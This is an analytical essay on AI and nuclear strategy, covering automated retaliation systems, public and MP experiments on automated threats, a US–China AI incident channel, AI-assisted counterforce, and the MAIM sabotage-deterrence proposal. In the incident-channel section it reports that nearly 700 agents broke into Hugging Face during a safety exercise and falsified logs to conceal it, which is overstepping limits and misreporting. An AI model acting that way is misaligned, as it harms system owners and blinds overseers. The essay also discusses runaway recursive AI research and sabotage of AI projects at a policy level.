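Some strategists have wanted to limit a state's ability to back down so that rivals believe its threats. Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, imagined a doomsday machine in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), with a computer that would destroy life on Earth if enough nuclear weapons hit the United States. Nobody could call this threat a bluff, because no frightened president would have to give the order. Kahn used the idea to show that a deterrent must be more than terrifying, and he rejected the machine because nobody could control it.

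The Soviet Union built a less extreme version called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which may still exist in some form. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was no link, it treated the leaders as dead and passed authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

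Soviet leaders didn't advertise Perimeter during the Cold War, which limited its value as a threat. It may have been more useful to the leaders themselves, who had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning if they trusted it to retaliate after their deaths. Even supporters of restraint might accept this argument for Perimeter, provided the officer in the bunker could really refuse to launch.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia invades Estonia and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain or elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other, an AI system will launch automatically when Russia's early-warning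 sensors detect the NATO attack. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO struck, and said whether they would support Britain joining the strike.

| | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 members of the British public | About 1,060 members of the British public | 117 British MPs |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
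| Design | Each person read one version | Each person read one version, with milder wording | Each MP read both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on believed chance of nuclear use | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up significantly | None, at about 39% in both versions |
| Effect on willingness to defy the threat | Lower; strong opposition to a strike rose from 10.9% to 20% | Lower, but not significantly | Support for a strike fell by about 9 points |
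| Effect on believed chance of an accident | Up over 13 points | Up significantly | No significant effect |

In the first study, Schwartz and Horowitz explicitly told participants that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the second study because a real system might include a way to cancel the launch.

The public found the automated threat more credible in both studies, but clearly became less willing to defy it in only one. MPs became less willing to defy it but didn't find it more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Either explanation is possible, but the MP study, which had the most relevant participants, doesn't support the simple theory that automation deters by making a threat more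 believable.

The scenario also removes the most important practical difficulty, which is finding out whether the automated system exists. Participants in both versions learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's orders, and those in the automated version also learned that the system was on. A real government would have to rely on satellite images, intercepted messages and Putin's speeches. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt could reduce the effect, but they suggest that a state might demonstrate its system, or that even a small chance of its being real could frighten an opponent.

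Automation makes a threat more credible because nobody has to decide to carry it out, but that also means nobody may be able to stop a mistake. Petrov was able to doubt a satellite warning that was caused by sunlight on clouds. An automatic system would need some other way to recognise such a false alarm, and hackers might feed it false warnings. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but the damage from a mistaken launch would be permanent. A switch that lets leaders cancel a launch would reduce this danger, but a rival that expects them to cancel a mistaken launch may expect them to cancel a suicidal one too, in which case the machine would add little to q.

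The first study's figures show roughly how the two effects might compare. With the usual values of 10 for G and 40 for C, suppose q is 0.3 without automation and the rival sees no danger of an accident. Raising q by 12.3 percentage points would make attacking worse for the rival by 6.15. But if the rival also sees a 13 per cent chance of being hit by accident while it holds back, S would fall by 5.2, cancelling about 85 per cent of the gain. This percentage is only a rough guide because the calculation treats answers from the British public as if they were a government's estimates.

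Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident might instead push an opponent to give way. That depends on whether giving way gets the automated system switched off. If it does, the danger adds to the pressure, which makes automation more attractive for compellence. If the system stays on regardless, the opponent remains in danger and has a reason to destroy it first.

The United States, China, Britain and France have publicly committed to human control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. If automated threats work even a little, those four countries have given up an advantage, which should make their promises slightly more convincing. Rivals would still have to check that the promises had been kept.

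### The US–China incident channel

A government that can't prove how its AI will behave can at least try to explain what it has done. In 2023, the United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in California, where Xi seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel. A follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned to American export controls. Restraint is hard to signal to a government that suspects the offer itself, and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

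Talks resumed after Mythos appeared. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. He excluded chip controls from it, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). On 25 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced both a dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term. The Chinese version, quoted beside it in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls them "AI incidents", and neither sentence defines an incident.

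Specialists interviewed for Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different ideas about which incidents should count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected a warning when an autonomous agent broke into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought the governments would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wanted both leaders to be told quickly if an incident touched nuclear command systems.

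Triolo also said that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The October Senate bill would require this of some Pentagon suppliers, but not of the whole industry. Even under good rules, companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. During a safety exercise in July, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

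A warning also has to be believed. If a Chinese ministry discovers an American agent in its network and Washington then calls it an accident, the ministry learns little, because Washington would say the same about a deliberate attack. An early warning is more informative, because an attacker who sent one would give the operation away. Suppose the ministry thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely, and expects Washington to send an early warning after 60 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks. If a warning arrives, the ministry should put the chance of an accident at about 86 per cent. The channel would therefore help most if the two governments used it before they were sure what had happened, though their lawyers and intelligence agencies may not like that.

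Former American officials argue that talks on AI safety give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing another reason to be careful about what it shares.

By November the channel was still a plan. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said the two countries were establishing it. He expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips for China days before Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the meeting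 Xi called for coordination on AI security risks and for human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported an agreement on safety. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, however, described no major breakthrough, only that both sides had pledged to cooperate more on AI, according to the Chinese account of the meeting. Neither government seems to have announced that the dialogue's November session took place. Chinese leaders can see new chip restrictions at once but mostly cannot see any American restraint in military AI.

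Even a working channel between the United States and China may close when they need it most. Their navies have held regular safety talks under a 1998 agreement to prevent accidents and miscalculation at sea and in the air. The talks stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and didn't resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The 20-month gap began just as tension over Taiwan made an accident more dangerous.

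## Whether AI built to win weakens nuclear deterrence

If an accident at sea led to war, each side would use AI to find the other's ships, launchers and radars. Some of these carry nuclear weapons or help to control them, so a state that only wanted to win the conventional war might also threaten its rival's second-strike capability. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that conventional attacks on a state's ability to retaliate may create incentives to strike first.

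People predicted the end of nuclear deterrence long before they worried about AI. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, describes a secret American study from 1983. It found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. Lieber and Press made a similar claim in 2006 and repeated it in 2023, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. No government has acted on such a claim, but AI might make possible what earlier plans could not do, above all tracking mobile weapons.

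In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined whether AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. They explained their reasoning in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast on global risks. A state could prevent nuclear retaliation by destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons, cutting the links that carry the order to fire them, or intercepting the missiles after launch. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI will help with all three but probably won't end deterrence.

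### Finding launchers and submarines

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they move often and hide in tunnels or under netting. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can analyze, so Winter-Levy thinks AI is well suited to searching for these trucks.

Faster tracking could greatly help an attacker find mobile missile launchers. A launcher last seen half an hour ago and driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If more satellites and faster analysis cut the gap between sightings to three minutes, the area would shrink to about 28 square kilometres, which a few nuclear warheads could cover. But a launcher that drives twice as fast has four times the area to hide in, and its owner doesn't need advanced AI to make it faster.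 The launcher can also drive another 10 kilometres if the attacker's missile takes ten minutes to arrive, so the attacker may need to redirect the missile in flight.

The 2026 war with Iran was a partial test. After five weeks and strikes on more than 12,300 targets, American intelligence believed that about half of Iran's missile launchers were intact, according to Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. That count may have included launchers trapped underground, which Israel left out when it estimated that 20 to 25 per cent were operational. The Pentagon's spokesman called the report "completely wrong". Iran had hidden launchers in tunnels and caves, and its crews moved the mobile ones after firing. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reports that American officials didn't know how many of the launchers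 they had destroyed were decoys, and that Iranian forces dug out buried launchers and reused them. According to *Missing Intelligence*, from the British defence institute RUSI, later assessments reportedly found that Iran still had up to 70 per cent of its pre-war mobile launchers.

American forces had AI to help them choose targets in this campaign and controlled the air over a much weaker country. The launchers carried conventional missiles, though, and a nuclear attacker could destroy whole areas instead of looking for each truck. But it would have only minutes or hours, rather than five weeks. The uncertainty about decoys may be the most important finding for a government considering a nuclear first strike, because it would have to know in advance that it had found everything.

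Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines are so quiet that two can collide because neither crew has detected the other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites used to look for wakes on the surface. But the defender can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could ruin an attack. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

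Submarines have been easier to track in the past. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) thinks AI and other technologies already make it possible to track and destroy mobile targets, including submarines and many missiles. One of his illustrations is a car insurer that tracks its customers through their phones. However, those customers agreed to install the app, while a submarine's crew tries not to send any signal on patrol. Bracken also expects no technological advantage to last long.

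### Command networks and time to decide

An attacker that couldn't find every weapon might try to stop the order to fire. American nuclear command and control includes more than 150 systems, among them satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI that finds software flaws could help an attacker break into some of them. Winter-Levy regards cyber operations as the most plausible way for AI to disrupt command and control, and the hardest to assess. Even a short interruption might give the attacker time to destroy more launchers.

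States have prepared for this too. Some bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and networks use different software and radio frequencies so that one flaw doesn't disable them all. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for what to do if the country has been destroyed. An attacker also can't rehearse on the real network without risking discovery. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* says no current model or simulation captures the whole system in a real crisis.

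Some of this work is presented as defence. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes AI in "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict a missile launch and disable the missile beforehand. The defender may intend to use this only against an imminent attack, but a rival would see software that can disable its own missiles before launch, and would have to guess how much evidence of an attack the defender would wait for.

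The remaining mechanism is a shortage of time to respond. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia or China and the United States. According to Pimpale's longer essay, leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a reply, which leaves them up to 15 to spare. A missile fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, leaving them about five minutes short. AI could help an attacker coordinate many such strikes and confuse the warning systems, though it isn't what makes the missile fast. If the defender has submarines safely at sea, its leaders can still retaliate the next day, but if they doubt that the submarines are safe, they may hand the decision to junior officers or to a machine.

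### What a 90 per cent success rate would mean

If an attacker has the same chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is the individual chance raised to the power of 100. Independence here means that missing one launcher doesn't make the attacker more likely to miss another.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
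|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | About 3 in 100,000 |
| 99% | 1 | About 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | About 90% |

AI that raised the chance of destroying each launcher from 90 to 99 per cent would therefore turn a hopeless attack into a bad gamble. The defender could respond by building another 100 launchers, which would cut the chance of complete success from 37 to 13 per cent. Missile defence would help the attacker as much as better targeting. If each of the original 100 launchers has a 10 per cent chance of surviving to fire one missile, and each missile fired has a 10 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that no missile lands is again 37 per cent.

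The assumption of independence is weak. The launchers might all use the same radio, so an attacker who could locate one by its signals could locate them all. Or the defender might have a jammer, never switched on in peacetime, that would disrupt the attack everywhere at once.

An attack might have a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher if it works as planned, but only a 50 per cent chance if the defender has a hidden countermeasure. If the probability of a countermeasure is 20 per cent, the average chance of destroying each launcher is about 90 per cent, but the expected result is either that nearly all the launchers are destroyed or that about half survive.

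| | Independent outcomes, 90% each | Possible shared countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that survive | 10 | About 10 |
| Chance that none survives | About 3 in 100,000 | About 72% |
| Chance that about 50 survive | Practically zero | About 20% |
| Chance that none survives if the attacker tries twice | About 37% | About 80% |

A defender that relied on the first column would feel much too safe, because launchers that share a weakness can all be lost together. But the attacker can't raise its chance of success much above 80 per cent by adding warheads while the countermeasure might exist. If it does exist, a second attempt would still leave about 25 launchers. The 20 per cent chance that it exists is also a guess. Even if the attacker's AI had tracked all 100 launchers perfectly for a year, it would have learned nothing about a jammer that the defender was saving for war.

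How many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack is a political question. Winter-Levy describes two views. Most academics think that a strike with even 10 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would do so much damage that winning the exchange would mean little. American governments have long pursued "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. This is Gray's argument about making threats believable. Supporters of damage limitation would value AI that destroyed most of a rival's weapons, even if it could never destroy them all.

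### The capabilities-gap argument

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, June 2026) argues that a first strike has been infeasible mainly because it costs too much. It lists six things an attacker must achieve together.

| Requirement | What has made it hard | What AI-assisted research might provide |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress launch on warning | The defender can fire before the attack lands | Software flaws that delay or confuse warnings, and faster missiles |
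| Destroy submarines | The attacker must track them all and hit them within minutes | Cheaper radar and laser satellites, and underwater drones |
| Destroy mobile launchers | They move before the attacker can strike | The same radar satellites |
| Destroy silos | Each needs almost a direct hit | More precise missiles |
| Stop surviving missiles | Interceptors cost more than missiles | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit |
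| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Fallout could kill tens of millions | Small, precise warheads that might kill tens of thousands |

He expects AI to make the biggest difference to submarines, missile defence and the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Leaders may object to using these weapons at all, however few people they expect to kill. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union when no other country had the bomb. But a rival that learned of such precise warheads would have some reason to think a first strike more likely.

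Pimpale relies mainly on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to neutralise it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the side with the missiles can always afford to add more. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, stopping a missile would become cheaper than adding one.

That is a hundredfold cut, however, and his article predicts that AI could reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. His example also uses one interceptor for each missile, but he writes in his longer essay that America's 44 existing interceptors are each 55 per cent accurate. If misses are independent, it takes six interceptors to have a 99 per cent chance of stopping one warhead. Decoys raise the cost further. The next table shows the cost of stopping one $1 million missile. Its last column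 adds nine decoys that the defence can't tell from the warhead.

| Price of an interceptor | One interceptor | Six interceptors | Six for the warhead and six for each decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $60 million | $600 million |
| $1 million | $1 million | $6 million | $60 million |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 | $6 million |

With convincing decoys, even the hundredfold cut leaves the interceptors more expensive than the missile. AI might also improve accuracy. At 90 per cent, two shots would be enough and the last figure would fall to $2 million. The attacker would still have to learn to recognise the decoys before it gained the advantage. Winter-Levy notes that rivals can stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data such a system learns from. They can also avoid missile defence with weapons such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

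Pimpale supports his price forecast with the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, 31 to 51 per cent of the cost would remain, so prices would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, the companies would also have to cut the cost of making their products by 68 to 80 per cent. Pimpale partly addresses this with the example of a star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing. It can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the maker has to recover its spending on design and tests. Military products require even more paperwork. Savings on these expenses are plausible, but the two companies' accounts don't show that prices would fall tenfold.

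The attacker also needs a long lead. Pimpale estimates that it would take two to five years to build these systems after gaining a large enough lead in AI, and that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. If the gap stayed that small, China would have equally good AI for most of the construction period. He thinks the gap may widen as AI speeds up its own development and countries guard their secrets better. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a more extreme view, in which self-improving AI puts American military research years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could change their conclusion.

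### AI that helps the hider

Most of these forecasts assume that the searching side has the better AI. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argued in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI may be more useful for deception than for searching. In Lonergan's summary, AI could become a "fog of war machine" that keeps a first strike too uncertain to attempt. A defender could use it to plan convincing false movements or to learn which decoys an image-recognition system mistakes for the real thing.

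Decoys cause trouble even for a very good detector. Suppose a defender has 100 real launchers and 300 fakes. If the detector wrongly dismisses 1 per cent of the real launchers, one will survive on average even if every missile hits its target. If the attacker adjusts the detector to dismiss fewer real launchers, it will fire more warheads at fakes. And if the defender finds a disguise that fools the detector once, it can use it on every launcher, which is the shared countermeasure from the earlier calculation.

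Geist also worked on RAND's report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. In it, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) divide warfare into contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and defence. They call their assessment preliminary, and it concerns war in general, but all four contests matter to a nuclear first strike. For example, finding launchers is useless if the defender can hide them faster, and breaking into a command network achieves less if junior officers can act without it.

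The contest over quantity is the most ambiguous. According to ScienceBlog, the report uses a First World War model in which 950 cheap drones defeat a more sophisticated force. In the best-known model from that period, Lanchester's square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so 950 drones would match 475 opponents that were each four times as effective. Large numbers of cheap machines could help an attacker that fills the sea with underwater drones, or a defender that fills its forests with decoys. Decoys are simpler to make, which favours the defender unless AI lowers the price of drones much faster than the price of decoys.

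### What each side would have to show

Pimpale's argument would be much stronger if somebody demonstrated that submarines trying to escape can be tracked continuously, not just detected occasionally. He accepts that satellites reveal submarines only for a time, so he adds underwater drones to follow them. He would also need evidence that AI lowers the price of finished hardware as well as designs, and that the leader can respond to new countermeasures faster than the defender can introduce them. Even with this evidence, nobody could test the whole attack, so a president would have to accept some risk that it would fail.

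Countermeasures work only if the defender knows it needs them, so Winter-Levy, Lalwani and Geist also have to show that a rival would detect improvements in American AI. A rival can see new satellites and interceptors, but it may not notice that American software has become much better at reading images the United States already had. The three would also have to show that a defender without advanced AI, such as Russia, could afford to keep adding decoys and launchers.

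Pimpale thinks a surprise strike in peacetime would be easiest, because Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and only some of their submarines at sea. Tunnels and netting along the roads don't protect a launcher parked at its base. But a conventional war would give both sides reason to disperse their forces before anyone considered a nuclear strike. A country using AI to win that war would then have to find the dispersed forces, though it would also have weeks to sink submarines and destroy radars one at a time.

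### Fear of a capability that may not exist

Pimpale argues that if major powers come to believe, even without proof, that AI may weaken their deterrents, they will have reason to build more weapons, rely on launch on warning and target one another's satellites and AI industries. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, likewise treats beliefs about technological progress as a separate influence on how much risk states will take when they bring AI into nuclear forces.

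Suppose a rival wrongly believes that it faces a 2 per cent chance of a disarming strike each year, and prepares to launch on warning. If this adds a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of a launch by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 20 years is about 10 per cent, even if the feared weapon does not exist. Winter-Levy gives less dramatic examples. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and crews that limit radio use to avoid detection are harder to control.

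Deliberately striking first is a more extreme response, and Jervis thought the incentive to do it was dangerous only in a crisis. In calm times, more warheads and faster launch procedures seem more likely. Supporters of damage limitation would add that the same belief makes American threats more credible, but under the decision rule any gain in q has to outweigh the fall in S.

False confidence in the country that has the AI may be as dangerous as its rival's fear. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and she expects him to have doubts. He might have fewer doubts if he had watched the same system do well in a conventional war, although he would have learned little from that war about countermeasures China had kept for a nuclear one. She and Winter-Levy want AI experts and nuclear experts in the same policy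 discussions, and want officials to be careful about describing AI as a wonder weapon that their country must get first.

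## How far nuclear-era reasoning fits general-purpose models

Strategists developed their ideas about deterrence for a weapon with one purpose, and those ideas may not suit general-purpose models. Software that searches for missile launchers clearly belongs in a discussion of nuclear strategy, because its targets are nuclear weapons. The case is less clear for a model that also writes code, translates letters and schedules supply trucks.

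### Is the choice badly posed?

Michael Horowitz holds that AI is closer to electricity than to a bomb. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask whether a country should build AI to deter war or to win it. Electricity powers both early-warning radars and the factories that make missiles for a first strike, and an army without it would be worse at both deterring and fighting. A government can still sensibly ask what a particular radar or missile is for.

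Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, want people to drop the term from these debates as far as possible and name the systems they mean. They sort military systems loosely into decision support, weapons, help with operations such as logistics, and office work, each of which fails differently. Clearview AI, which says it has collected two billion pictures of faces from Russian social media, has offered Ukraine face-recognition software whose overall reliability is unclear. A wrongly identified face and a late supply truck might both count as failures of "military AI", but a rule that prevented one would do nothing about the other. Wood and colleagues add that people can seldom judge whether a use is acceptable from the system alone, because so much depends on where and how it is used.

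This objection defeats many general claims about AI and deterrence. But the comparison with electricity fails in one important respect, because a language model has tendencies of its own and may carry them from one job to another. In Kenneth Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved very differently under the same rules. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, observe that AI systems increasingly filter what commanders see and so shape the options they consider. If one model writes the intelligence summary, ranks the targets and drafts the campaign plan, a tendency to favour escalation could affect all three. The developer who fine-tunes that model does face a choice between building it to win and building it to deter, even though AI as a whole does not present one.

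### Seven differences from the bomb

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies a vocabulary, helps identify policies that are likely to fail and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Fujimoto and Benz use the comparison partly because nuclear arms control has the longest record of rival superpowers making verifiable agreements. But people can keep using nuclear terms where the facts behind them don't hold. Each feature in the table supports a particular argument about deterrence, and that argument may fail if models lack the feature.

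| Feature | Nuclear weapons | General-purpose models | Argument that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | One | Thousands, mostly civilian | A state can limit or give up the weapon itself |
| Countability | Governments can count missiles and estimate warheads | They can count chips but not abilities | Rivals can agree on how their forces compare |
| Cost of copying | Every bomb needs scarce uranium or plutonium | Copying the file is cheap, though running it takes chips | Control of materials keeps the number of owners small |
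| Owner | Governments | Mostly companies | One leadership makes the threats and keeps the promises |
| Certainty of effect | Everyone knows what a bomb does to a city | The effect depends on the task, the data and the enemy | Even an overconfident leader fears retaliation |
| Attribution | Satellites can see where a missile came from | An attack can pass through other people's computers | The victim knows whom to punish |
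| Record of non-use | Nobody has used one in war since 1945 | Armed forces already use them in war | Any use crosses a line that both sides recognise |

The argument for giving up a weapon applies only to particular systems. A state can scrap a missile without damaging its economy, but it would lose a great deal by giving up general-purpose models. It could still promise not to connect a model to its launchers. Hatz reports that scholars mostly don't call competition in AI as a whole an arms race for this reason, though they accept that it may include one.

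Countability and certainty of effect matter most in combination. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting" and that estimates of its abilities are often wrong, so two countries might go to war because both expected to win. They cite James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist explanations for war*. To illustrate his reasoning, suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and fighting would cost each of them 10. If both know that one would win 60 per cent of the time, war is worth 50 to that state and 30 to the other, a total of 80, so some division of the 100 is better for both than fighting. But if one expects to win 70 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, they value war at 60 and 50, a total of 110, so no division of the 100 gives both what they expect from war.

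Now suppose the war would be nuclear and would do 200 in damage to each state. The same overconfident states would value war at −130 and −140, so either would accept almost any settlement. Nuclear deterrence can therefore work between rivals who disagree about which is stronger. Deterrence by superior AI lacks this advantage, because a rival that doubts the AI is superior will also doubt how much damage it would suffer. This is a serious weakness in the argument for deterring war by building AI to win it, unless the war could become nuclear.

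Easy copying weakens the case for nonproliferation but does not eliminate it, because a stolen model is of limited use without the computers to run it. Several proposals that Hatz reviews therefore treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium. Copying also makes a model hard to destroy. If a state keeps its model's weights at 20 sites and an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of wiping each one, the chance of destroying every copy is about 12 per cent. The data centres that run the model are much easier to find and hit than the stored copies.

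Cold War theorists could assume that one government controlled each arsenal. Private ownership of AI laboratories complicates promises and threats, although a government can still threaten to retaliate for attacks on them. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, suggests that the United States may have to announce which private laboratories an enemy must leave alone. Otherwise, an enemy might think that sabotaging a company is a commercial crime rather than an attack on the country.

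Deterrence by punishment also weakens when nobody can identify the attacker, but denial is unaffected because a repaired network resists intruders whoever they are. A country can no longer send a dramatic signal by using AI in war for the first time, and rivals can't treat that first use as crossing a line. A narrower norm of non-use might still hold. No state is known to have let a language model order a nuclear launch, and a rival would have good reason to see the first such delegation as a break with the past.

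### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the fullest attempt so far to build a nuclear-style deterrence policy for AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, might dominate every rival, and that a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid for sole dominance, and hope that the threat of sabotage would deter states from making one. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

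The activity they most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs a better one. A state that saw a rival attempting this could escalate in steps:

1. covert sabotage that degrades a training run;
2. open cyberattacks on the project;
3. physical attacks on data centres or their power supply;
4. wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

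Each step gives the rival a chance to stop before the next. The threat of sabotage depends on the saboteur seeing the project in time, being able to damage it seriously and being willing to risk retaliation. The rival must also be able to tell which projects would provoke sabotage and believe that others would be left alone.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage is feasible now. The leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that their owners can't easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could interrupt the fragile supply of the best chips for months or years. States could protect their projects better, but they would lose time and money in the race.

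### Would sabotage deter anyone?

A 2025 commentary from RAND, by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, makes an objection that the decision rule turns into a simple result. Halting a programme, they point out, costs a state about as much as losing it to sabotage. If the cost of sabotage is C, the value of refraining, S, is then −C. The chance of successful sabotage needed to deter the state is

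(G − S)/(G + C) = (G + C)/(G + C) = 1

Only certain sabotage would be enough to deter a state from racing, whatever the size of the prize, because a state that refrains has already given up the programme it might lose by racing.

MAIM's defenders have two possible answers to this problem. Hendrycks and Khoja say that threats should apply to especially dangerous methods, such as recursion, so a state that complied could keep the rest of its AI. Suppose a government values the prize at 1,000 and would lose 40 from sabotage but only 5 from giving up recursion. The required chance of successful sabotage falls slightly, to about 97 per cent. If the government also fears its own project, the required chance falls much further. If recursion has an even chance of escaping control, with a loss of 900, its expected value is only 50, and a 61 per cent chance of sabotage would deter the government. MAIM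 may therefore depend on governments being quite frightened of superintelligence as well as of sabotage.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that sabotage could achieve even that. The institute has long warned of losing control of superintelligence. Abecassis writes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and that developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved version. In two tabletop exercises about an AI race, players acting for the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both projects slowed but continued.

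Mutual delay may not even help the side that is behind. Suppose one project needs 12 months and its rival needs 19. If each loses 11 per cent of its computers and slows in proportion, they will need about 13.5 and 21.3 months. The leader still finishes first, and the gap grows from 7 months to almost 8.

The fourth step, attacks on other targets, would make the threat more frightening. If it raised the loss from defiance from 40 to 2,000, while the loss from refraining stayed at 40, a 35 per cent chance of being hit would be enough to deter. But the policy would then have changed from denial to punishment, and the risk of war would be much higher. Abecassis considers this the likely result if sabotage can only delay a project.

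### Red lines that nobody can see

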